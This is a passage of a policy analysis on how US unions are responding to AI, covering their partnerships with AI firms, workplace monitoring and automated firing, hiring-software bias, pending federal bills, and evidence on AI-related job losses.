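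The AFL-CIO has tried to satisfy both camps. At its June convention, it adopted a resolution that data centers should be built with union labor and that technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs. Its president, Liz Shuler, had already described jobs versus communities as a "false choice". The resolution is closer to the building trades' position, since it would allow construction under those conditions. Nelson said it fell short.

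### The teachers' union and its partners

Among the unions that signed, the AFT has the most visible ties to AI companies. In 2025, it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a New York training center for teachers, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Truthout's *The labor movement is divided over how to deal with AI*. Weingarten said other unions' training work, such as the carpenters', had inspired it.

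The union has since negotiated with two of its three funders. On 8 September 2026, the AFT (2026) and its New York City local announced a legally enforceable privacy and safety standard with Microsoft, citing the absence of "any meaningful federal and state rules" on AI in schools. Modan (2026) reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that Anthropic signed in November. The company may use information about students and teachers only for authorized educational purposes, and schools control how long it keeps the data.

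The agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), lets any school district request the same protections. The company can word them differently when it adds them to its existing contract with a district, so districts will still have to check the wording before they sign.

The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the union for making this deal with a company that funds the union's academy. It also objects that Weingarten shared the Pro-Human Assembly platform with Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict of interest is real, because a union that takes a company's money has a reason to go easy on it.

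Criticism has also come from the right. In December, Vice President JD Vance accused the AFT of making a deal to put AI in schools. Weingarten (2026), in *Response to JD Vance's Misinformation*, answered that the union is not a school district and could not make such a deal, and that it had acted because the administration would not. That is a fair reply about the privacy agreement, but it doesn't answer the objection to the academy, which presumably helps its funders by making teachers more comfortable with their products.

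Weingarten has spoken out despite the money. A pause on frontier AI would directly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September the AFT also asked the Treasury secretary to investigate the financial risks of the industry's borrowing. She has been more careful about data centers. The AFT does not support halting their construction, although its affiliate, the American Association of University Professors, does, and she told reporters that the union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO". Deferring may become difficult, since a pause on frontier AI would probably reduce demand for data centers.

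### What the partnerships do to the unions' bargaining position

A company with union partners can point to them when it is accused of being against workers. OpenAI can cite the Michigan campus, which makes the letter's complaint about "tech oligarchs" less damaging. Mills Rodrigo argues that the divisions have also kept labor leaders from turning local anger about data centers into a broader campaign on AI.

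The building trades see their usefulness to the companies as a source of strength. NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room" when a project needs local support. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that growing public opposition to AI puts construction unions in a good position to demand much more, including job protection and a share of the profits. There is little sign of this so far. NABTU's two announcements with OpenAI promise training, safety and union construction jobs, but neither mentions people whose jobs AI might replace.

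Weingarten answers that refusing to deal with the companies would leave schools with no protection while Congress does nothing. She still wants the safeguards "embedded in law", according to Modan. But lawmakers who would rather not legislate could treat the agreements as a substitute for legislation.

The partnerships have probably done less harm on state law. The IBEW and the sheet metal workers opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, and the alliance they later joined with OpenAI is fighting limits on construction, not rules on how employers use AI. A union can consistently want both the building work and the state protections. A bill that combined faster approval of data centers with preemption of state AI laws would be harder for the building trades, because they would have to weigh the work against the protections.

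## Monitoring and automated decisions at work

The letter gave no examples of how employers' software harms workers, but two of the four lead organizations gave many in testimony to Congress the same year. Tanya L. Goldman, a fellow at Workshop and a former federal labor official, testified before a House subcommittee on 3 February, and Steffens, of We Build Progress, testified before another in April. *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman* (Goldman, 2026) includes the same poll numbers, in nearly the same words, that appeared in the letter 12 weeks later, so the organizers probably reused part of it.

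Both witnesses described workplace monitoring and automated decision systems, which employers usually use together. Workplace monitoring is the collection of data on workers through software, cameras, sensors or location tracking. An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions on hiring, schedules, pay, discipline or dismissal.

### From a scan to a dismissal

A hypothetical warehouse packer logs in to a handheld scanner at the start of an eight-hour shift and scans every package she packs. Each scan records her identity, the location and the time. The system divides the number of packages by the hours worked and compares the result with a target of 100 an hour. If she packs 720 packages, she averages 90 an hour, and her score for the day is 90 percent.

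The software also measures the gaps between scans. That day it recorded 48 minutes without a scan. A conveyor belt was broken for 30 of them, and she was in the bathroom for the other 18. Excluding those gaps, she packed 720 packages in 7.2 hours, or 100 an hour. But the system can't distinguish a broken conveyor from an idle worker unless someone enters the reason.

Goldman described how employers feed data from electronic devices into systems that assess performance and inform discipline, and said workers often have no way to correct an error. In a hypothetical example, a system drafts a warning after a worker scores below 95 percent for a week. After the third warning, it recommends dismissal, and a supervisor responsible for 80 people approves with a click.

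The packer may never see her own score, but her supervisor does, and the company that supplies the software may too. In most states, according to Steffens, nothing stops an employer from selling the data to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Employers can also buy data to evaluate applicants. Steffens said this trade "is happening right now" but cited no figures for how many employers sell their workers' data. The worst outcomes she described, such as shared databases that blacklist union supporters, were warnings about what could happen.

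Employers monitor office workers through their computers. Steffens named three products, ActivTrak, Teramind and Hubstaff, that capture a remote worker's screen at intervals of a few minutes and give the manager a summary each day. Other tools estimate "idle time" from mouse movements or changes to a document. Employers track delivery drivers and repair technicians with GPS and cameras in their vehicles. In 500 American restaurants, Burger King was testing a headset with a chatbot called Patty, which listens to conversations with customers and rates employees' friendliness, apparently by checking for key words.

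Hiring software ranks résumés, scores interviews and may reject an applicant before anyone has read the application. Commonly, a model is trained on data about past employees to find applicants who resemble the successful ones, but it can pick up coincidences. Goldman gives the example of a model that predicts high performance from being named Jared or having played lacrosse in high school. Other tools assess applicants' facial expressions and the tone and pitch of their voices.

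Once people are hired, software can also assign their shifts and set their pay. Goldman quoted a finding by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, that an app for gig nurses can pay two nurses different amounts for working the same hour at the same hospital.

### How common it is

Steffens told the subcommittee that nearly three-quarters of American employers use tracking tools, 59 percent watch employees' screens in real time, and 37 percent use live camera feeds to watch remote workers. These figures all come from a survey by ExpressVPN, which sells software for hiding internet activity and benefits when people feel watched. The figures may still be right, but they are a poor basis for legislation.

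The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a better survey in February 2025. Anna Milanez and colleagues asked managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that partly or fully automates managers' tasks, such as giving instructions, monitoring and evaluating. In the United States, 90 percent of firms used at least one such tool, a figure Goldman also cited. The definition covers even a firm that only uses software to assign shifts, so the survey does not show that 90 percent of employers score workers the way the warehouse scores the packer. Managers said the tools often improved their decisions, though some worried about unclear accountability and workers' health.

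Estimates for hiring vary even more. Steffens said, without citing a source, that more than 90 percent of employers use some form of AI to screen applicants. Goldman quoted the Center for Democracy & Technology, which signed the April letter, as saying that survey estimates of the share of employers using AI in recruitment and hiring range from a third to the vast majority.

Another of Steffens's claims is out of date. She said that Amazon "is now expanding" its surveillance with SPOC, a mapping tool that combines data on subjects such as union activity at Whole Foods and the presence of local union chapters, but the article she linked to is from October 2020. Her evidence on the company's campaign against a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, is newer. Researchers found that Amazon had monitored more than 40 Facebook groups, most of them private, for posts about complaints and planned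 strikes.

Most American employers therefore appear to use some software to manage or monitor people. The bills in Congress are mostly about automated warnings and firings recommended by a system, but neither witness had a reliable figure for how many workers experience either.

### Effects on injury, stress and output

Goldman argued that aggressive productivity standards push warehouse workers to unsafe speeds and injure their muscles and joints. Goldman's main example was a 2023 case in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited Amazon after an employee at a delivery station in Colorado Springs reported such injuries. The citation was a regulator's accusation about one site, and it concerned the pace of work more than the tracking.

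Stronger evidence comes from inside the company. In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate labor committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's own analysts had found a link between how fast warehouse workers moved and how often they got hurt. Amazon said that a later internal review found the analysis flawed. Even if the analysts were right, a warehouse could set a dangerous pace without software, but monitoring makes the pace easier to enforce because the system detects every pause.

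In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, covering 23,461 people, in a meta-analysis of electronic performance monitoring. They found that monitoring slightly increased stress and found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when employers were open about it and kept it less invasive. Most of the research predates current AI tools, which collect more data and evaluate workers faster, so the effect on stress could be larger now.

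Goldman went further and linked constant surveillance to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. One of the two sources cited is a 2024 article by Paul Glavin, Alex Bierman and Scott Schieman, based on a survey of Canadian workers. A survey can show that monitored workers report more distress, but the monitoring may not be the cause, since employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely.

Monitoring can improve performance in particular workplaces even if its average effect is zero. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee reported in 2015 on 392 American restaurants that had installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell by 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent, apparently because servers put more effort into selling. Employers therefore have some reason to think monitoring pays, at least where it targets a specific problem.

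Both witnesses' organizations also accept that the technology can help workers. Goldman said it could flag hazards, and the We Build Progress briefing attached to Steffens's testimony mentions equipment that shuts down automatically when it detects danger and schedules that reflect workers' preferences. Neither gave numbers for these benefits.

### Bias in hiring software

Steffens said that untested hiring tools can favor résumés with white and male names. Her source is a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington. They took more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, changed the names on the résumés, and had three language models rank how well each résumé matched a job. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with women in 11 percent. These are shares of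 statistical tests and do not mean that 85 percent of the chosen applicants would be white. The models were also general-purpose, and a company might adjust them before selling a hiring tool.

A larger experiment the following year gave a different result for women. Jiafu An and colleagues had the models behind several well-known chatbots score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men and Black men lower than similarly qualified white men. They estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Black men did worse in both experiments, but the conflicting results for women suggest that the bias depends on the model and the task. An employer can't assume that a product is fair because a different one passed a test, so there is good reason to test each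 one.

Many proposals, including Goldman's, rely on a person to catch such errors. Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues tested this in 2025 by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of jobs using simulated AI recommendations. People followed severely biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. The packer's supervisor, who oversees 80 people, is unlikely to do better.

Automation in hiring can also work well. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment in 2025 in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12 percent more job offers and were 17 percent more likely to still be in the job after a month. Human recruiters made the decisions in both cases. The AFL-CIO wants roughly this division of labor, with software collecting information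 and people making the judgments, though a recruiter can still be too quick to trust a machine's account of an interview.

### What federal law already requires

In nearly every state, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, including a low score. Federal law protects a packer dismissed for a low score only if something else about the dismissal is illegal.

If she is pregnant and the warehouse has agreed to extra bathroom breaks, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act may make it illegal to punish her for taking them. Goldman gave nearly the same example. The Americans with Disabilities Act similarly protects workers with disabilities, and the Family and Medical Leave Act protects many workers who need time off for a serious illness. She would have to show that the breaks counted against her, which is hard without the data.

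Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to decisions made with software, and it covers some rules that look neutral but harm one group more than others (disparate impact). If women at the warehouse lost their jobs far more often because of bathroom time, the company would have to show that its target was job-related and necessary. But Goldman said that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, had dismissed every complaint based on disparate impact. The statute has not changed, so workers can still sue on their own, but they have to pay for lawyers and statisticians or find someone who will.

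The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector workers who organize or act together over working conditions, even where there is no union. If the packer and her coworkers had complained about the target and the warehouse used its data to pick them out, the dismissal would be illegal. The National Labor Relations Board could order her reinstatement with back pay, but it cannot fine the company. Steffens called the penalties "laughably slight" and said that the board had a backlog of more than 15,000 cases and took a median of more than 400 days to bring charges. In 2025, its general counsel's office withdrew a memo on when electronic monitoring interferes with organizing. The withdrawal did not change the law, but it removed a detailed account of how the agency would apply it.

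If a warehouse deducts 18 minutes of bathroom time from a worker's pay, she could recover the wages plus an equal amount in damages, because Labor Department rules generally count breaks of up to about 20 minutes as paid time. Office workers face the same problem when software treats a still mouse as time off. OSHA can act against a pace of work that causes serious injuries, but workers cannot sue under the federal workplace safety law themselves.

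Applicants may also be able to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act to see how they were judged. The law requires employers to notify people and give them a copy before rejecting them based on certain reports bought from outside companies. Goldman's testimony cites a January 2026 lawsuit in which applicants are trying to use the law this way against Eightfold, a hiring software company. If they win, many automated applicant scores could count as reports covered by the law.

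Steffens said that no federal law requires employers to tell workers that they are being monitored, though a few states do. No federal law gives the packer a general right to see her score, correct the record of the 30 minutes lost to the conveyor, or appeal to a person. If the system misjudged her and she had no protected reason for the gaps, she has no federal claim.

### The bills that the letter seems to praise

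The letter did not name the bills it praised, so identifying them requires inference. Three bills fit what it said about civil rights and workplace surveillance.

The AI Civil Rights Act is the easiest bill to match to the letter. According to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), Senator Edward Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it on 2 December 2025, and the president of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights joined them at the announcement. The Leadership Conference later signed the letter. The bill also has the legal structure the signatories wanted. Whitford (2025), in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*, described it as a floor for states to build on.

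The surveillance bill the letter praises is probably the Stop Spying Bosses Act, but a 2024 bill of that name expired with the previous Congress, and sponsors did not introduce the current one until June 2026, about eight weeks after the letter. The signatories may have meant the earlier bill or may have known that a new one was coming. The No Robot Bosses Act, on automated decisions, was already before the House when the letter came out.

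Later endorsements support the inference. *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), a release from Markey's office, lists five of the letter's signatories as supporters of both worker bills: the AFL-CIO, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Communications Workers of America, the National Employment Law Project and the Service Employees International Union. National Nurses United, which did not sign the letter, also endorsed both bills.

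#### The Stop Spying Bosses Act

The House text of the *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) covers employers with 11 or more workers and protects contractors and applicants as well as employees. Employers could collect data on workers only for listed purposes, such as quality control, safety, paying wages, complying with the law and assessing performance. They would have to collect as little data as possible by the least invasive means. They could not collect data on off-duty workers, or use data to identify union supporters, learn workers' immigration status or predict emotions unrelated to the job. The bill would also ban the sale of workers' data.

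When she was hired, the packer would learn what the scanner recorded, who could see it and how it affected decisions about her. Employers could assess performance only over periods of at least a day. The warehouse could probably still compare her 720 packages with a daily target of 800, but it could not penalize her for one slow hour.

When the company fired her, it would have to tell her what kinds of data it had used. She would have at least seven days to review the data, compare it with combined figures for similar coworkers, correct the entry for the broken conveyor and ask the company to reconsider. The company could still refuse. The bill gives her a right to accurate data, but it does not protect her from an unreasonable target or require a human to make the decision.

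A new division of the Labor Department would enforce the law, and state attorneys general, workers and, for some violations, unions could sue. Employers could not force workers into private arbitration. A worker who won would get at least twice her actual losses. A court could add $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation of the rules on collecting, using or correcting data, or up to $40,000 if the violation was willful or repeated. If an illegal refusal to correct the data cost the packer ten weeks' pay at $800 a week, she would get at least $16,000, before any additional damages.

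#### The No Robot Bosses Act

According to Weykamp, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said at the federation's March summit that employers must not "fire us by app just because a machine told you to". The House text of the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) comes closest to making that a law. It would forbid employers with 11 or more workers to rely exclusively on an automated decision system to decide hiring, discipline, dismissal, pay and other conditions of work.

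Before an employer could use a system's output at all, someone would have to test the system for effectiveness and discrimination. An independent tester would have to check it for bias every year and publish the results. A person with relevant experience would have to confirm each output independently. Within seven days of the decision, the worker would get a plain-language explanation and a copy of the data. The worker could dispute the output and appeal to someone who had not taken part in confirming it.

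The supervisor's click would not be enough to dismiss the packer. Someone would have to look into the 48 minutes, and might well find out about the conveyor. If that person approved the dismissal anyway, the packer could appeal. She could also have opted out of management by software at the start and asked for a human manager, though that right could be expensive to honor in a warehouse built around its software.

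Before suing, she would have to notify the Labor Department and her state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join. A court could award up to three times her losses and another $5,000 to $20,000. If she lost the same $8,000 in pay, she could receive up to $44,000 for a first violation that was not willful. As under the Stop Spying Bosses Act, employers could not require arbitration, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

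The House and Senate versions may differ on the central ban. *AI Accountability Agenda*, a document from Markey's office, says employers could not rely "primarily" on automated systems, while the House text says "exclusively". Under the House wording, the packer's warehouse could argue that a supervisor's quick approval meant it had not relied exclusively on software, though it would still have to meet the separate requirement of meaningful human oversight. That argument would be much harder to make if the ban said "primarily".

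#### The AI Civil Rights Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* covers housing, credit, health care, policing and many other areas as well as employment. It would make both the companies that develop algorithms and those that use them liable for discrimination. Its protected characteristics go beyond those in Title VII to include income level, immigration status and limited English proficiency.

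The bill's treatment of disparate impact is its most important part for workers. Under Title VII, a worker usually has to identify the particular practice that caused the unequal result, which is hard when the practice is inside a proprietary model. Under the bill, courts would treat the algorithm as a single practice unless the company proved that the algorithm's parts were separable. The company would then have to show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate purpose, and it would still lose if an alternative could serve that purpose with less unequal effects.

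Before releasing an algorithm, its developer would have to assess whether it could plausibly cause harm and, if so, hire an independent auditor. The ban on discrimination has exceptions for private clubs, noncommercial research, companies' tests of their own systems for bias, and efforts to increase diversity by widening a pool of applicants.

This bill would help the packer a great deal if the bathroom gaps hurt pregnant workers more than others, or if the target hurt older workers more. She could not use the ban if the system treated everyone equally badly. The bill might eventually let her appeal to a human, but the Federal Trade Commission would have two years to write the rules on when companies must offer an appeal. The bill provides only for a commission study on explaining how an algorithm reached its result. The commission, the states and individuals could all enforce the law.

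| What the packer could do | Federal law today | Stop Spying Bosses Act | No Robot Bosses Act (House) | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that she is monitored | No general right | Yes, when hired | Yes, if the data feeds decisions about her | Yes, through a notice about the algorithm |
| Correct the conveyor error | No general right | Yes, at any time | She can dispute the system's output | Depends on future rules |
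| Get a human decision | No | No | Yes, and an appeal to a second person | Depends on future rules |
| Challenge a discriminatory target | Yes, often at her own expense | Only under existing law | Yes, if the employer skipped required testing | Yes, with more of the burden on the company |
| Challenge a target that is too high for everyone | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No |

#### Where the bills stand

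None of these bills is close to passing. The two worker bills went to the Senate's labor committee and the House Education and Workforce Committee, among others, and the AI Civil Rights Act went to each chamber's commerce committee. At the end of August, the bill-tracking site LegiScan's page *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) showed no action in the Senate since the day of introduction. Its page *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) showed the same for the House version of that bill in early September. All of the bills will expire in January 2027 if Congress does not pass them first.

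The sponsors are nearly all Democrats, joined in the Senate by Bernie Sanders, an independent. One Republican, James Moylan, the delegate from Guam, introduced the No Robot Bosses Act with Representatives Suzanne Bonamici and Chris Deluzio. *Keeping the “human” in human resources*, by employment lawyers at Constangy, therefore described the bill as bipartisan. But Moylan's support helps the bill less than that label suggests, because territorial delegates cannot vote when the House passes a bill. Valerie Foushee's support may be more useful. She is a co-chair of the House Democratic Commission, and the official record lists her as an original sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act, so at least one of the people the April signatories were trying to influence already supported one of these bills.

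### Employers' objections

Employers say that monitoring protects people, and sometimes it does. A camera can warn a tired driver, and a sensor can stop a machine before it crushes a hand. The Stop Spying Bosses Act permits data collection for health and safety, so a general objection to the bill on safety grounds fails. The disagreement is over what else employers may do with the data. Steffens quoted a school bus driver who said that cameras installed to protect children now recorded drivers during breaks, and that managers used the footage in personnel matters. Under the bill, an employer would have to disclose each purpose for collecting data and use the data only for those purposes, so it could not use safety footage to discipline workers unless it had disclosed that purpose.

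The objection about trade secrets is stronger. The House version of the No Robot Bosses Act requires employers to explain what a system measures, how it measures it and how its output affected the decision, with no exception for confidential information. A hiring company might fear that applicants would learn to game its test or that competitors would copy it. The Senate version cites the federal definition of a trade secret, which suggests that its drafters tried to address this. Workers rarely need the source code. The packer needs to know that the system counted 48 minutes against her, and an employer has no good reason to keep that secret.

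Many employers could not give a full explanation. The Employer Handbook's *The No Robot Bosses Act*, a post by a lawyer who advises employers, warns that most employers cannot explain how their vendors' systems work. Supporters of the bill could reply that a company should not fire people with a tool it does not understand. Putting some of the work on the vendor would still be fairer, because the vendor can test a product once for all its customers. According to Markey's release, the Senate version requires evaluations from developers as well as employers.

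Cost is the best argument against the details of the bills. The House version of the No Robot Bosses Act defines an automated decision system so broadly that an employer could need annual independent testing for a spreadsheet that helps a manager rank salespeople. The tests would also have to show the lack of "any potential discriminatory impact", a standard that probably no hiring method could meet, including an interview by a person. Under the Stop Spying Bosses Act, workers would have to opt in each time an employer transferred their data to a service provider, unless another law required the transfer. Read literally, that could require new consent every time a company sent workers' hours to its payroll contractor.

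A court could also award up to $500 per affected worker for a first failure to disclose monitoring, which could total $100,000 at the packer's warehouse. That seems reasonable for a company that hid its monitoring but harsh for one that sent an incomplete notice, and the bill leaves it to judges to weigh how serious the violation was. The bill's exemption covers only employers with fewer than 11 workers. Congress could fix most of these problems with narrower definitions and an exception for routine payroll, while keeping workers' rights to notice, correction and human review.

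Finally, employers can argue that existing law is enough, and it does cover decisions with an unlawful motive or effect. Discrimination is already illegal whether a person or a program does it, and the Employer Handbook calls it risky even now to rely on automated output alone. Better funding for the agencies, which Goldman also asked for, would help with such cases. But existing law depends on workers noticing a violation, and they can't easily do so when nobody has to tell them about the monitoring. It also does nothing about plain mistakes, so a larger EEOC budget would not help the packer who lost her job because of a broken conveyor.

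## Job losses, income support and collective bargaining

The signatories also warned that AI could "dramatically impact the economic stability of working families". By December 2026, researchers had fairly good evidence that AI was making it harder for some young people to get a first job, but much weaker evidence that it was putting large numbers of people out of work.

### Missing white-collar jobs

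In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and a nonprofit called RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. About 31.9 million people had such jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Less than half of the shortfall is therefore an actual decline, and the rest is expected growth that did not occur.

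The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which years the researchers treat as normal. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, used 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9 percent a year, and found a shortfall of about 3 million. A longer baseline that includes the financial crisis has a lower average growth rate. Over seven years, assuming 0.6 percentage points more growth a year adds about 1.4 million jobs to a projection of this size, so the choice of baseline can double the estimate without any new evidence about AI.

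The researchers acknowledged that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain some of the gap. Their figures on job postings are closer to a test of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the broader economy. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of an industry's postings, that would mean a drop to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. This is a small change, and the average includes the boom years.

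Two dozen companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It is not a labor group, but it aims to help workers train for new jobs, so it has a reason to emphasize workers who need training. Its corporate backers, though, presumably do not want to be blamed for a lack of jobs.

### Young graduates

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), one of the four lead organizations, is more skeptical about AI's role. Its *Class of 2026*, a series of three blog posts by Elise Gould and Joe Fast in May, examined the job market for graduates aged 22 to 27. Gould and Fast averaged data from the government's monthly household survey over the 12 months to March 2026 because each month's sample of young graduates is small.

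Gould and Fast found a weak job market for young graduates but little clear sign that AI was the cause. Unemployment had risen faster for young graduates than for the workforce as a whole, yet 85 percent of them worked in occupation groups that had grown strongly since 2023. Employment in the information sector, where many people expect AI to affect jobs first, had fallen by 8.5 percent since 2023. But the sector employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute, and had expanded rapidly just before the decline. Gould and Fast mostly blamed low hiring in every industry. Workers were also staying in their jobs, and that combination is hardest on people who don't yet have a job.

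Their main test compared young people with and without degrees. On an index of occupations' exposure to AI, where the average occupation scores zero, young graduates averaged 1.00 and young workers without degrees −0.61. If AI were causing the weak job market, the graduates should have done worse, but unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups.

This is a sensible first check, but it could miss a real effect. Non-graduates may have lost work for unrelated reasons, such as high interest rates. The occupation groups are also very broad. The largest, with 42 percent of young graduates, includes both nurses and programmers, so a rise in nursing jobs could hide a fall in programming jobs.

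*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published in September, avoids one of these problems by sorting graduates by what they studied. According to the paper, employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Sorting by major is better for finding people whom AI has kept out of a field. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop still counts as highly exposed, whereas Gould and Fast's data would class that person as a low-exposure worker.

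Gould and Fast fairly reported earlier studies on both sides. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found that, in exposed occupations, employment had fallen more for entry-level workers than for older ones. Economists at the Dallas Fed traced the declines to a lack of hiring, not layoffs. But the Yale Budget Lab found no fall in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These results are compatible if employers are keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody has shown how much it contributes.

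### Call centers and pay

Chatbots can already do much of the work in call centers, but Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubt the industry will collapse. Some economists expect higher productivity to support employment, and other researchers think AI's weaknesses will keep people answering the phones. These predictions do little to settle whether call center jobs will last.

AI could also make it easier for employers to move the work to cheaper countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labor across borders more easily once software handles the language. If a call center replaces an American with a worker abroad who uses an AI translator, AI is partly responsible for the lost job, even though the number of jobs worldwide stays the same.

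Families can also become less secure without anyone losing a job. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment firm Apollo, compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of what people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify the occupations that use AI most. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7 percent lower than in the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The loss was concentrated among the lowest earners. Edlich and Slok estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

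That would be a lot of money for a low-paid family. But the measure covers only one company's product, and the occupations that use it heavily may differ from the rest in other ways that affected pay after 2023. The estimated 24.3 percent reduction for service workers is so large that it needs confirmation from other data.

Forecasts are much more dramatic than anything researchers have measured. In the McKinsey consultancy's report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 6 to 16 million workers in declining occupations may need different jobs over the next decade. More than 70 percent of the decline in employment would be in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, and only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining. McKinsey also thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, so its forecast is mainly about how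 hard it would be for workers to change jobs. If the forecast is right, the letter's warning about working families was reasonable, even though the best evidence so far concerns college graduates.

### AI or employer power

Nine days after the letter went to Congress, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, economists at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), discussed AI in a webinar. Their alarm level about AI and the labor market was "pretty low", according to notes published by EPI (2026). By contrast, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, who chairs EPI's board, had just called unregulated AI the biggest threat to working people of our lifetime.

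Bivens and Zipperer think that technology largely determines how fast the economy grows, while policy and institutions determine who benefits. They made the historical case in 2024 in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power*, where they blamed slow wage growth on weaker unions, a federal minimum wage that lost value and a shift in macroeconomic priorities. In their view, employers can use AI against workers because workers were already weak. The remedy would be stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment, most of which would be a good idea even without AI.

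The two economists also suspected that some companies were "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. They described a recession as the nearer danger. Spending on data centers and spending by people made richer by AI stocks together accounted for about half of American growth in 2025, which they called a narrow and fragile base. If the AI boom ended, a working family could therefore lose its income even if AI had not replaced any workers.

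Their view has influenced the letter, which says the risks "are not new" and refers to "persistent power imbalances in the labor market". But a worker's bargaining power depends partly on how much the employer needs the worker. A strike at a call center costs the company little if software can answer the phones. In that case, AI could reduce workers' bargaining power in a way that no change in labor law would fully reverse. History would then be a poor guide, because earlier machines replaced a narrower range of work.

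Bivens and Zipperer partly accepted this. Asked what to do if AI did cause unprecedented job loss, they said ownership would have to be redistributed, since the owners of AI would gain while everybody else lost. They also suggested a "token tax" on AI use to slow it down. The letter's requests are less drastic. Bivens and Zipperer's diagnosis is more convincing about the past 40 years than about the next ten, and the evidence on graduates has fit it less well since May. Unemployment benefits and unions would still help workers whichever side is right about the cause.

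### Counting the jobs that AI affects

Part of the disagreement comes from poor data, which is presumably why the signatories praised bills to improve it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), one of the signatories, suggested making several federal sources more timely and detailed. These include the official list of occupations, which the government revises only about once a decade; O*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in each job; and the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks companies whether they use AI. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that official data can also miss the jobs that new technologies create. Improving only the count of job losses would therefore give a lopsided picture.

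The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is probably one of the bills the signatories had in mind. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. Each quarter, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had decided not to fill, where AI was a substantial reason. Reports would be due within 30 days of the quarter's end. The department would write rules on which other private companies must report, and would publish the results and send them to Congress.

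The question about unfilled positions is useful because there is more evidence that AI has reduced hiring than that it has caused layoffs. But employers often cannot know the answer. Even layoffs are hard to attribute to AI, and it is harder still to say why a company did not create a job. For example, a bank with 400 loan processors might buy software that handles a third of applications, lose a large client in the same quarter and lay off 100 people. A manager could honestly attribute all 100 layoffs to AI, or none of them. The right number depends on what the bank would have done without the software, which nobody can observe.

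Employers also have reasons to understate or exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its layoff notice form whether automation was a cause. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had said yes, according to Bloomberg. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers had publicly attributed to AI. A company may be more willing to tell investors than a labor department that it is replacing people with software.

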